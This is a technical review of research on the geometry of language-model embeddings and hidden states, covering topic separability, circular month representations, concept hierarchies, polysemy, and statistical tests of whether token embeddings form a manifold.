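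Technical vocabulary could also explain the result, since a word like "genome" identifies an abstract as biology. Saglam and colleagues masked the words in each abstract that are rarest in general English and repeated the test on the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but the other pairs of fields could still be separated with high accuracy up to 50 or 60%. In an example masked at 50%, a human reader can tell that the text is technical but not which field it belongs to.

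Saglam and colleagues take this as a sign that information about the topic is spread over many subtle cues. Some of those cues may have little to do with meaning. The median mathematics abstract is 141 tokens long and the median biology abstract is 245, and masking words does not hide length or punctuation. Comparing abstracts of matched length would help test whether length is one of the cues.

In another experiment, they gave models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step, which adds about 15 tokens. The hidden states of these two groups separated even more cleanly than those of different topics. Adding the difference between the groups' average hidden states to a hidden state often made a model reason step by step without the instruction, so that direction has some causal role. But the clean separation after such a small change also means that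 almost any consistent difference between prompts can make groups separable, not just a difference in topic.

Separability and low dimension are also different properties. Saglam and colleagues searched for boundaries in the full hidden states, so a boundary may rely on directions that hold little of the variance. Running the same test inside the subspace that holds 90% of the variance would show whether the topics are separable there too.

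### Why text would produce this structure

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive some of these patterns from how often words appear near each other. They start with simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, an ancestor of today's language models that learns only from pairs of nearby words. Such a model in effect compresses a large table with one entry for each pair of words i and j:

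M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if more often. The embeddings consist of the main eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The patterns that account for the most co-occurrence therefore become the directions with the most variance.

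Now take the months. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same relationship as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors of any table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for the month at x is proportional to

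[a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …]

The first two coordinates trace a circle. The later ones add ripples with two cycles a year, three cycles and so on. How quickly the ripples shrink depends on how fast co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), and showed that for many evenly spaced words this gives

aₙ² ∝ 1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

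With σ = 1, co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every six months of separation. The waves with two cycles a year then have 27% as much variance as the circle, and those with three have 12%. Most of the variation among the twelve points therefore lies in a plane, although they could spread over eleven dimensions. This low dimensionality comes from the text, whatever the design of the model.

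The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and a bent sheet for places on a map. It also explains why a linear formula can recover a year or a latitude from a vector, since a sum of enough waves reproduces a straight line.

Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

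The proofs cover only the simple models. Karkada and colleagues found that their predicted curves closely matched the hidden states of large language models, but the larger models also respond to context in ways the theory leaves out. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof from shifts to much more general symmetries. One example is the circle of fifths from music theory, which appears in learned vectors for chords.

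These results only partly support the linear account. The months lie mostly in a flat plane, but within it they form a loop, which is a curved one-dimensional manifold. Each ripple bends the loop into further directions, so PCA can find many dimensions even though a single number, the date, determines the position on the loop. The theory also doesn't cover all kinds of meaning. Karkada and colleagues point to related work that explains analogies such as king and queen, but they say the geometry of hierarchies, such as mammals within animals, remains unexplained.

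### Concept geometry and meaningless categories

Some of the boldest claims about linear geometry concern these hierarchies. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) represent a concept such as "animal" as a vector in the space of the output table. They predict that the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", so that a model can specify the kind of animal without changing how animal-like a word is. They also predict that the members of a category should form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They report both patterns in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

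Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the same patterns appear even where there is no semantic structure. They reran the published code with new categories. "Joy" was roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Right angles and polytopes also appeared for categories of about a hundred random objects each, and for the animal categories after the team replaced the trained output table with random numbers.

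They trace the right angles to two causes. One is the number of coordinates. The cosine similarity between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Vectors in the Gemma model have 2,048 coordinates, so the standard deviation is 0.022, and two random vectors are typically within about a degree of a right angle.

The other cause is whitening, which Choe and colleagues apply before they measure angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the tokens spread equally in every direction, and this pushes the token vectors towards right angles with each other. If there were at least as many coordinates as tokens, the vectors could all become exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we call them a category and represent it by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3.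 Then m · a = 1/3 and m · m = 1/3, so m · (a − m) = 0. The step from the category to its member is perpendicular to the category's vector, even though the category is arbitrary. (Golechha and colleagues give a similar example with the sum in place of the average. This relation fails for the sum, but their conclusion still holds.) Real models have far more tokens than coordinates, so the relations hold only approximately.

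The polytopes are even easier to get, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a modest number of others, so different categories will look cleanly separated whatever they contain.

The objection doesn't refute the theorem. Choe and colleagues derive the right angles from a definition of what it means to represent a concept, and a model could satisfy that definition. But measured right angles can't confirm the theory if random categories produce them too. They would count as evidence only if the angles for real hierarchies were clearly closer to 90 degrees than those for invented ones.

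Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds on this theory but defines concepts by their attributes. "Can fly" and "hunts" each correspond to a direction with a threshold, and "bird of prey" is the region where both apply. This version makes more specific predictions, such as which animals fall on which side of each threshold. But it needs the same control, because in thousands of dimensions a direction can be fitted to separate a small set of animals by almost any labels.

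The objection weakens the work on opposites much less, because that work uses directions that are not perpendicular and does not use whitening. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening as a comparison, and it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. This is consistent with the complaint about joy and sadness, since whitening removes overlaps between directions that are also present in people's judgments.

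*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examines features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active components. Features that tend to be active in the same texts also lie near each other, far more than they would if their positions were random.

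## The case that embeddings form pieces of different dimension

An embedding table gives each token one vector, which is a problem for words with several meanings. A mole can be a birthmark or a spy, so the vector for "mole" should be close to the vectors for both "birthmark" and "spy". But those two words are unrelated, so their vectors should be far apart, and two points close to a third can't be far from each other. The argument that word embeddings can't form a manifold began with this problem. Later researchers measured dimensions instead, first in embedding tables and then in the hidden states of whole texts.

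### Words with several meanings

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, start from an imaginary space with one point for every possible meaning. They suppose, generously, that this space is a manifold. A real language uses one word for several of these points, which amounts to gluing the points together. Jakubowski and colleagues call the result a pinched manifold. It still looks like a manifold around most words, but around "mole" it looks like several sheets that touch at a single point. (Synonyms cause no such trouble, since two words with the same meaning simply get the same vector or two vectors that are close together.)

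One can detect a pinch by removing the point. If two sheets touch only at that point, removing it leaves two pieces, whereas an ordinary sheet stays in one piece. The number of pieces around a word should therefore match its number of meanings.

Real word vectors are scattered points, so one has to estimate the pieces by clustering. Jakubowski and colleagues compute a score that they call topological polysemy:

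1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Take the word's n nearest neighbours and leave out the word itself.
3. Keep only the direction from the word to each neighbour, which places the neighbours on a sphere of radius 1.
4. Merge the neighbours into groups, closest first, and record the distance at each merger.
5. Add up the distances. The score is proportional to this sum.

Neighbours that share a meaning should merge early, and groups with different meanings should merge late, so more meanings should give a higher score.

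They computed word vectors with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on texts from a 2010 competition on distinguishing word senses. The competition provided human counts of the meanings of 100 test words. With 50 neighbours, the score had a correlation of 0.42 with these counts. For example, "house" has 14 meanings and scored 29.0, while "reap" has two and scored 26.7. Common words tend to have more meanings, but the score was almost uncorrelated with word frequency, so frequency doesn't explain the result.

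The correlation was much weaker, at 0.085, in a larger sample of 62,049 words with an entry in WordNet, a database of word meanings. This corresponds to less than 1% of the variance. Jakubowski and colleagues point out that their training texts were limited and that WordNet draws very fine distinctions. The best number of neighbours also differed between the two samples. With 10 neighbours, the correlation vanished for the 100 test words but rose to 0.12 for the WordNet sample.

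The score also depends on dimension, which is a more basic problem. It adds up the distances of all 49 mergers among the 50 neighbours, but an extra meaning may add only one long merger. The other distances depend mostly on how widely the directions spread. On a smooth two-dimensional sheet, the 50 directions lie on a circle, so the distances add up to less than 6.3. If the 50 directions are all perpendicular, each distance is 1.41 and the sum is 69. A word on a smooth high-dimensional surface can therefore score far higher than a word at a pinch between two low-dimensional sheets.

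Jakubowski and colleagues also tested their idea on the competition's task. They clustered each word's neighbours and assigned every occurrence of the word to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text. Their best version came second among the methods they compared. But it used 5,000 neighbours, about 4% of the vocabulary, and clusters in such a large neighbourhood can be useful even if the word's vector is not a singular point.

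Temčinas had already looked for a pinch at "bank" in *Local Homology of Word Embeddings* (2018). He took 155 words, nearly all about water or finance, and linked two words if the angle between their vectors was below a chosen limit. At a limit of 78°, the words linked to "bank" split into a large group about finance and a small one with "river", "levee" and "shore". In a second set of vectors, "river" was on its own at limits from 66° up to 70°, where "house" connected it to the finance words.

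This is what a pinch should look like, but "supermarket" and "syndicate" also formed pieces of their own at some angles, and neither is a second meaning of "bank". Choosing words from two unrelated topics also helps create a gap between them, which other words might bridge in a full vocabulary. When Temčinas tried to sort all 155 words into strata, most groups contained a single word.

Jakubowski and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker in models that use context, because such models can give "mole" a different vector in each text. GPT-2's embedding table still has one vector per token, so the argument could apply to that table.

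But a pinch doesn't by itself produce different dimensions. If two 16-dimensional sheets touch at a token, a ball around that token holds twice as many points at every radius as it would on one sheet. This raises the whole volume-growth curve but leaves its slope at 16. Evidence that pieces have different dimensions requires slopes that differ between tokens or change along a single token's curve.

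### Volume growth in three embedding tables

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues looked for such slopes in the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Llemma-7B is a model for mathematics and Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model, each with about 7 billion parameters.

They plotted the curves for three of GPT-2's tokens, "#", "$" and "¢", and saw fairly straight stretches with knees between them above a count of 10 tokens. A follow-up paper puts the knees for "$" at distances of about 3.8, where the slope falls, and 4.0, where it rises. In the stratified account, the ball around "$" first fills a high-dimensional piece, then grows along a lower-dimensional one, and then reaches another piece.

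The two knees can separate three pieces despite being close together, because counts grow very quickly in high dimensions. At the slope of 53 estimated for "#", increasing the radius from 3.8 to 4.0 multiplies the number of tokens by about 15.

Robinson and colleagues judged these knees by eye and called them compelling evidence. When they applied a formal test in 2025, they found no significant change of slope for "#", and the changes for "$" and "¢" did not meet the threshold they used for their main results.

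The 2024 paper also gives dimension and curvature estimates for every token. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the tokens in each group.

| Model | Tokens | Number | Median dimension | Range | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | without digits | 48,563 | 498 | 384 to 566 | −63 |
| GPT-2 | with digits | 1,694 | 15.8 | 10.7 to 22.1 | −2.39 |
| Llemma-7B | without digits | 31,972 | 10.5 | 9.44 to 11.2 | −169 |
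| Llemma-7B | with digits | 44 | 6.84 | 4.92 to 9.07 | −170 |
| Mistral-7B | without digits | 31,985 | 5.64 | 5.14 to 6.07 | −5,036 |
| Mistral-7B | with digits | 31 | 2.83 | 0.51 to 5.21 | −5,693 |

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. If the estimates are right, and tokens of different dimension belong to one connected space, that space can't be a manifold.

GPT-2 provides the best evidence. It has many number tokens, and the range of their estimated dimensions is far below that of the other tokens. Lee and colleagues' local PCA also gave numbers the lowest dimensions, although the difference was much smaller. The estimates for the other tokens have two peaks. Tokens in the lower peak are mostly whole words, many of them about dates and current events, and word fragments become more common as the dimension rises. The estimates therefore vary with real differences between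 kinds of token, whatever they measure.

The estimate of 498 is very sensitive to small differences in distance. To double the number of tokens in the ball, the radius has to grow by 4.5% at a dimension of 15.8 but by only 0.14% at a dimension of 498. A typical token without digits must therefore have many other tokens at almost exactly the same distance. Quemy's cluster of short vectors near the origin is one possible reason.

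### How far the evidence goes

The results for Llemma and Mistral are much weaker. Robinson and colleagues warn that 44 and 31 number tokens are too few for firm conclusions. (They also say that the two models use the same set of tokens, which makes it odd that the counts differ.)

The dimension of 6.84 can't be the dimension of a piece that consists of Llemma's numbers, because the fit leaves out the tokens closest to "7". In the curves that Robinson and colleagues plotted, about 100 tokens in Llemma and 150 in Mistral lie at the same distance from the central token, possibly because of rounding. They left these tokens out, so each fit begins at a count of 100 or 150. Neither model has that many number tokens, so even if all of them were the closest neighbours of "7", the fitted part of its curve would cover only other tokens.

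They chose these ranges by inspecting the curves, and they moved the starting point to avoid "contamination from points of different strata", which assumes that there are strata. The choice of range also has a large effect on the estimated dimension. The 2025 paper gives a median dimension for Llemma of 4,096 (the full number of coordinates) at short distances and 11 at longer ones.

At most about a quarter of the number tokens in either Llemma or Mistral can have a local dimension of 0, which means that the count doesn't rise at all over the fitted range. Robinson and colleagues report that nearly half are isolated in this way, but in their own quartiles, three-quarters of Llemma's number tokens have a dimension of at least 4.92, and three-quarters of Mistral's have at least 0.51.

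The method works well on simple shapes. Its median estimates for a circle, a sphere and a flat disc were between 0.96 and 1.97, close to the true dimensions of 1 and 2. It also gave the right dimensions for a ball, a disc and a circular arc joined together. But none of these shapes has more than three dimensions, so the test is weak evidence that estimates in the hundreds are accurate.

Curvature was harder to estimate. A flat disc has a curvature of 0, but half of the estimates for the disc fell outside the range from −65 to 117. This shows how noisy the estimates can be even in two dimensions, especially near an edge. These numbers aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's −63, because curvature depends on the unit of length.

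The negative curvature could also come from uneven density. If a token is on the outskirts of the vocabulary, with most other tokens on one side, the density of tokens increases with distance from it, and the curve bends upwards even on a flat surface.

Uneven density can change the estimated dimension as well. Suppose that the number of tokens per unit of volume changes with distance from a token as r^a, on a manifold of dimension d. The count then grows as

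v ∝ r^(d + a)

and the slope is d + a instead of d. On a two-dimensional sheet, a density that rises in proportion to distance gives a slope of 3, and one that falls in proportion to distance gives a slope of 1.

Very high slopes are possible too. Suppose a hermit lives 1,000 km from a city that is 10 km across. If 10,000 people live within 995 km of the hermit and a million live within 1,005 km, the count grows by a factor of 100 while the radius grows by 1%. The slope is about 460, although the Earth's surface is two-dimensional throughout. The curve also has a knee on each side of the city. So a single manifold with uneven density could produce both the knees and a spread of dimension estimates like GPT-2's.

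Estimating density and dimension together is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Martinez and colleagues mention a 2006 method that does this by fitting a mixture of groups, each with its own dimension and density.

### Whether the pieces are joined

Robinson and colleagues used t-SNE to see whether pieces of different dimension touch. This method arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) made similar maps in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*. GPT-2's number tokens mostly form an "archipelago" away from the main group. The largest difference in dimension may therefore be between two separate pieces, each of which could be a manifold.

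The main group provides better evidence for a junction, because the estimated dimension changes abruptly along a line drawn across it. Robinson and colleagues argue that t-SNE is continuous, so tokens close in the embedding table stay close on the map. But t-SNE adjusts the positions of all points step by step instead of using a fixed formula to place each vector, and it can separate neighbours or put unrelated groups side by side. A connected patch on the map may therefore come from disconnected pieces, and the reverse is also possible.

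Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts*, tried to recover Llemma's token space without using its embedding table. They prompted the model with each token in turn and used the probabilities of the tokens that followed as its coordinates. They proved that, with enough measurements, these coordinates preserve the topology of the token space for almost any model, but not its distances.

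This could help with the problem of density, because a true dimension should stay the same when the coordinates change, while one that comes from points crowding at a particular distance may not. However, the researchers checked only that the dimensions were preserved and left other features, including whether the same pieces meet, to future work.

Robinson and colleagues also use the geometry to explain why GPT-2 is bad at mathematics. A transformer is a continuous function, so they expect it to map nearby number tokens to nearby outputs and use them interchangeably. Dey and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llemma more than 160,000 mathematical questions, and Llemma answered five times as many correctly as GPT-2.

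But Llemma has about 56 times as many parameters, and its developers optimised it for mathematics, so it would probably have done better with any embedding table. A fairer comparison would use two models of the same size, trained the same way, that differ only in how they represent numbers. Continuity also doesn't force a model to confuse nearby tokens, since a continuous function can move nearby points far apart.

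Curry and colleagues tracked the local dimension of the agent's internal vectors from screen to screen in their coin-collecting game and found that it usually spiked before the agent reached a coin. They suggest that each stratum corresponds to a different course of action and that the dimension rises where strata meet. However, the spikes could also reflect a change in the density of similar screens.

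### Groups of texts

Li and Sarwate looked for strata among the embeddings of whole texts. They took 500 texts from each of six sources: long film reviews from IMDB, sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, Amazon product reviews, short pieces of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, tweets and news articles. They ran all 3,000 through several language models and kept the output of the last hidden layer.

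They then trained a second, much smaller model to sort the embeddings. It consists of seven "experts", each with its own dictionary of 32 vectors, called atoms. An expert approximates a text's embedding z as a weighted sum of its atoms:

z ≈ γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + … + γ₃₂a₃₂

The experts differ in how many of the weights may be non-zero. The first may use 8 atoms for each text, the second 12, and so on up to 32. An expert with a limit of 8 can use different atoms for different texts, so it describes a collection of 8-dimensional subspaces. The expert with a limit of 32 can use its whole dictionary for each text, so it describes a single subspace of up to 32 dimensions. Texts from a low-dimensional part of the space should need fewer atoms.

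A gating network sets how much each expert contributes. It compresses the embedding into a shorter vector, takes the dot product of this vector with a learned vector for each expert, and applies softmax to get seven weights that add up to 1. The final approximation is the weighted sum of the experts' approximations. Training adjusts the dictionaries and the gating network together.

Finally, Li and Sarwate divided the texts into five strata, though they don't explain how they got from seven weights to five groups. For each stratum, they counted the PCA directions that cover 75% of the variance. They also averaged the experts' atom limits, weighted by how much the gating network used each expert. The table gives the PCA dimension first, with the average atom limit in brackets. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the DeepSeek model is small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

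| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 (20.7) | 2 (18.4) | 4 (21.0) |
| 1 | 11 (20.2) | 16 (18.6) | 9 (17.0) |
| 2 | 10 (19.7) | 4 (11.7) | 3 (21.3) |
| 3 | 13 (20.5) | 16 (19.1) | 12 (20.4) |
| 4 | 5 (19.5) | 13 (17.1) | 8 (22.9) |

Texts from similar sources tended to share a stratum, and the two newer models separated the sources more clearly than RoBERTa. Li and Sarwate conclude that the embeddings form a collection of manifolds of different dimensions.

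The two measures in the table don't support each other well. If the gating network gave all seven experts equal weight, the average would be exactly 20. RoBERTa's averages are all between 19.5 and 20.7, so there is little sign that its strata need experts of different complexity, even though the strata's PCA dimensions range from 5 to 15. In the Llama model, strata 0 and 1 use almost the same number of atoms but have dimensions of 2 and 16. In the DeepSeek model, the stratum with the lowest dimension has the second-highest average. Only stratum 2 of the Llama model is clearly low on both measures.

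Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five in advance, so only the differences between the strata could be evidence for their conclusion. But unequal dimensions are unsurprising, because almost any division of an irregular cloud of points produces some groups that are longer and narrower than others.

PCA can give different dimensions for groups of points on the same manifold, because it measures how far each group extends in each direction and does not measure how the space continues between groups. For example, consider two towns on a flat plain, one 10 km long and 1 km wide, the other round. In a PCA of the first town's houses, one direction covers about 99% of the variance, so the town's dimension at a 75% threshold is 1. The round town needs two directions, so its dimension is 2. Both towns stand on the same two-dimensional plain, and only the density of houses varies across it.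 A single manifold with uneven density could likewise give dimensions from 2 to 16 in the Llama model.

The choice of texts makes this explanation more plausible. Three of the six sources are about films, but their texts range from short phrases to long reviews. The other sources differ in subject and style. A difference between strata could therefore come from length, genre or subject. Length could affect the variance directly if the embedding is an average over tokens, because averages over many tokens usually vary less than averages over a few.

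It would help to repeat the experiment with equal-length texts from several genres, and with texts of different lengths from a single genre. Another useful control would be to run the method on artificial points from one smooth manifold with six dense regions. If the method again found five groups with unequal dimensions, the original result would not be evidence for strata.

Martinez and colleagues do not fix the number of strata in advance. They train a neural network to remove noise from data, then add slight noise to a point many times and record the direction in which the network pulls it back each time. Near a smooth sheet, nearly all these pulls are perpendicular to the sheet, so the sheet's dimension is the number of coordinates minus the number of independent directions among the pulls. They repeat this for every point, discard dimensions that only a few points have, and count the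 different dimensions that remain.

Martinez and colleagues tested the method on a circle that crosses a sphere, placed in a 50-dimensional space. Without noise, local PCA and the MLE estimator also found the right dimension for most points, but with a little noise their accuracy fell quickly towards zero. This matters because text embeddings are unlikely to lie exactly on thin sheets. However, the new method can't distinguish strata that have the same dimension. Two of the five strata in the Llama model have dimension 16, so the method would count them as one.

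## A statistical test of whether token embeddings form a manifold

In the 2024 paper, identifying the knees in the volume-growth curves was a matter of judgement. At NeurIPS 2025, Robinson and colleagues presented a formal test to replace that judgement. For each token tested, the null hypothesis is that its neighbourhood is smooth and doesn't bend too sharply. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a curve at least as irregular as the observed one. They reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.001.

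### Thickened sheets and Theorem 1

Data that follow a smooth surface are usually a little noisy, so the points form a layer with some thickness, like the thick paper described earlier. The slope therefore falls from 3 to 2 as the ball grows larger than that thickness.

Suppose the card is 2 mm thick and has 10 points per cubic millimetre. For a point halfway through the thickness, the slope is 3 up to a radius of 1 mm, where the ball contains about 42 points. The ball contains about 230 points at 2 mm, 984 at 4 mm and 4,000 at 8 mm, so the slope is about 2.5 between 1 and 2 mm, 2.1 between 2 and 4 mm, and 2.0 between 4 and 8 mm.

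The card is an example of what Robinson and colleagues call a fibre bundle. Its base S is the flat sheet, and the fibre at each point of S is a short line through the card's thickness. Formally, a fibre bundle is a manifold T, possibly with edges, together with a smooth map p from T onto S whose matrix of derivatives has rank dim S at every point. The fibre's dimension is dim T − dim S, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for the card. A card that narrows into a wire is not a fibre bundle of this kind, because the fibre's dimension has to be the same everywhere.

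Theorem 1 describes how the volume around a point grows in such a space. It assumes that T is compact, has finite volume and sits smoothly in the latent space with reach τ. Let v(r) be the volume within distance r of a given token. There is then a distance ρ, no larger than τ and different for each token, such that for small r

v(r) = O(r^dim T) if r ≤ ρ

v(r) = v(ρ) + O((r − ρ)^dim S) if r ≥ ρ

O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". In the proof, ρ is the radius at which the ball first reaches an edge of T. Up to that radius, the ball can grow in all the dimensions of T. Beyond it, the ball's volume can grow only as fast as its projection onto S.

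On logarithmic axes, Robinson and colleagues read this as a curve made of straight segments, with slope dim T at small radii and dim S at larger ones. Since S never has more dimensions than T, the slope cannot increase as the radius grows. For a manifold without edges, the curve has a single slope.

This reading is only approximate, because the theorem gives upper limits on the volume and not the exact shape of the curve. A straight wire meets all the theorem's conditions. If the wire has 10 points per centimetre and the ball is centred 1 cm from one end, the ball holds 20 points at a radius of 1 cm, 30 at 2 cm, 50 at 4 cm and 90 at 8 cm. The slope drops from 1 to about 0.6, then rises to 0.7 and 0.8. A gentle rise in the slope can therefore come from a nearby edge.

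Uneven token density is a bigger concern. The theorem allows density to vary, but it describes only small radii, where density hardly changes. The test needs balls large enough to hold the tokens required to fit a slope. At that size, a dense region some distance away can raise the slope even on a perfectly flat surface.

### The decision rule

The software computes the distance between every pair of tokens, which takes most of the 12 hours that one model needs on an old desktop processor. It then tests each token's curve for a change of slope at a smaller and at a larger radius. A significant change in either direction rejects the hypothesis of a manifold without edges. A significant increase also rejects the hypothesis of a fibre bundle, but a decrease doesn't, because a fibre bundle can produce one, as a thick sheet of card does.

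Robinson and colleagues illustrate the rule with the curves of "#", "¢" and "$" in GPT-2. The curve for "#" has no significant change, so the test rejects neither a manifold nor a fibre bundle, though the neighbourhood may still not be smooth. The slope for "¢" falls at a distance of about 3.9, which counts against a manifold but is consistent with a fibre bundle. The slope for "$" falls at the first knee, which counts against a manifold, and rises at the second, which counts against a fibre bundle too. The changes for "¢" and "$" are not significant at the 0.001 threshold, so these examples only show how the rule works.

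The table gives the results that do reach it. The last column is the number of p-values below 0.001 expected by chance if each token is tested once.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre bundle rejections, smaller radius | Fibre bundle rejections, larger radius | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
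| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

### How many rejections could be chance

If every neighbourhood were smooth, about one test in a thousand would still give a p-value below 0.001. That would produce about 165 false rejections across the four models. Robinson and colleagues found 195 rejections.

The preprint says that the smallest p-value reported for each test accounts for multiple testing, without naming the correction. If all the p-values had been corrected this way, multiple testing would not undermine the 195 rejections. But the full lists in the appendix look uncorrected. Uncorrected p-values are spread evenly when the null hypothesis is true, so chance alone would give GPT-2 about 30 between 0.0004 and 0.001, and it has 29. Mistral has 17 where chance predicts 19, and Pythia has 24 where it predicts 30. Llemma fits badly, with 6 where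 chance predicts 19.

GPT-2's list also contains " laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, with different p-values. Each entry therefore seems to represent a change of slope rather than a token, and the 68 entries probably cover 66 tokens. If each token had two chances to fail the test, more than 50 entries would be expected by chance. Quemy later ran the published software on 4,000 of GPT-2's tokens and got three rejections, when about four would be expected by chance.

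The smallest p-values are another matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk per model, the threshold is about one in a million for GPT-2 and Pythia and 1.6 in a million for the other two. If the listed p-values are uncorrected, seven tokens pass:

- " Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2
- "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma
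- " CV" in Mistral
- " psychotic" in Pythia

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict and tries to keep false alarms to 5% of all rejections, lets 15 through.

Seven tokens out of 164,543 is very few, but a space with even one singular point is not a manifold, so a single sound rejection would be enough. However, p-values this small may not be accurate. Each count on a volume-growth curve includes all the tokens counted at smaller radii, so the errors along the curve are correlated. A test that treated them as independent would give p-values that are too low.

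Under the decision rule, 172 of the 195 rejections involve only a fall in slope, which a slightly thickened smooth surface would also produce. These rejections are therefore consistent with tokens lying near a smooth surface, though not exactly on it. The 23 rises are harder to reconcile with this view, but " Xan" is the only one that passes the Bonferroni threshold, and Pythia has none.

### Which tokens fail

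Robinson and colleagues say that GPT-2's irregular tokens can only start a word, but by their own labels this is true of 45 of the 68 entries. GPT-2's vocabulary stores most common words with a leading space, so a random sample of it would also contain many such tokens. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or short strings with little meaning on their own, yet the list includes " Hebrew", " Austria", " chairman" and " reasonable". For Llemma and Mistral, they report a mixture of word beginnings and fragments.

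They also connect the fibre bundle rejections with words that have several meanings, as Jakubowski and colleagues' pinched manifold would predict. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" becomes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But the same list contains " Malaysian", " Palestinian", " laughable" and "Thankfully", which are hardly ambiguous, and many ordinary English words have more than one meaning. The explanation would need evidence that irregular tokens have more meanings on average than other tokens of similar frequency.

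According to Robinson and colleagues, Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, so if ambiguity in English caused the irregularities, the same words should fail the test in both models. Setting aside a few tokens in other scripts that aren't identified in the lists, the two models have no irregular tokens in common. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training affects each model differently. That is possible, but false positives would also differ between the models, because random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016 would rarely overlap.

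### Reach

A knee is evidence against a smooth surface only if it occurs at a radius below the surface's reach. Beyond that radius, the ball may contain another part of the same surface that has curved back towards the token. For example, the rise for "$" at 4.0 would not be evidence against a smooth surface with a reach of only 3.

Robinson and colleagues could not know the reach of a manifold that may not exist, so they estimated it from the volume-growth curves of a random sample of tokens. This means they used the same kind of curve both to set the limit and to run the test. They acknowledge that reach is hard to estimate from samples. They say that if the true reach is lower than their estimate, any manifold that fits the data well must be highly curved, and distances measured along it will be unreliable.

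If density is fairly even, a sound rejection therefore shows that the neighbourhood is either singular or more sharply curved than the chosen reach allows. The distinction may not matter much to a user of the embedding table, since linear approximations work poorly near both singular points and tight bends. But it matters a great deal for the stratified account, because a tight bend does not require a second stratum.

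### Dimensions across the table

Robinson and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on any single token. They also use the slopes to estimate a dimension for each token, and because these estimates vary so much, they conclude that none of the four embedding tables is a manifold overall. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the estimates.

| Model | Smaller radius | Larger radius |
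|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

Either argument can hold without the other. If the table consisted of separate manifolds of different dimensions, like the paper disc and the distant wire, the test could reject nothing. A table could also contain a few irregular tokens while nearly all the others had the same dimension.

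The second argument has no p-value, so it depends on how reliable the estimates are, and those for Llemma look doubtful. Llemma's median at smaller radii is 4,096, compared with 10.5 in the 2024 paper, most likely because the new fit includes the roughly 100 equidistant tokens that the earlier one left out. If the count jumps by 100 at a single distance, the slope is practically infinite, and the estimate would be capped at 4,096, the number of coordinates. At least three-quarters of Llemma's tokens have this value, so its estimates at smaller radii hardly vary and don't support the argument.

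At larger radii, the middle half of Mistral's tokens have estimated dimensions from 5 to 9, and the middle half of Llemma's from 8 to 14. Estimation error could produce ranges this narrow. The estimates for GPT-2 and Pythia vary more, and GPT-2's have at least three peaks. Random error around one true value would not normally produce several peaks, but groups of tokens with different densities could.

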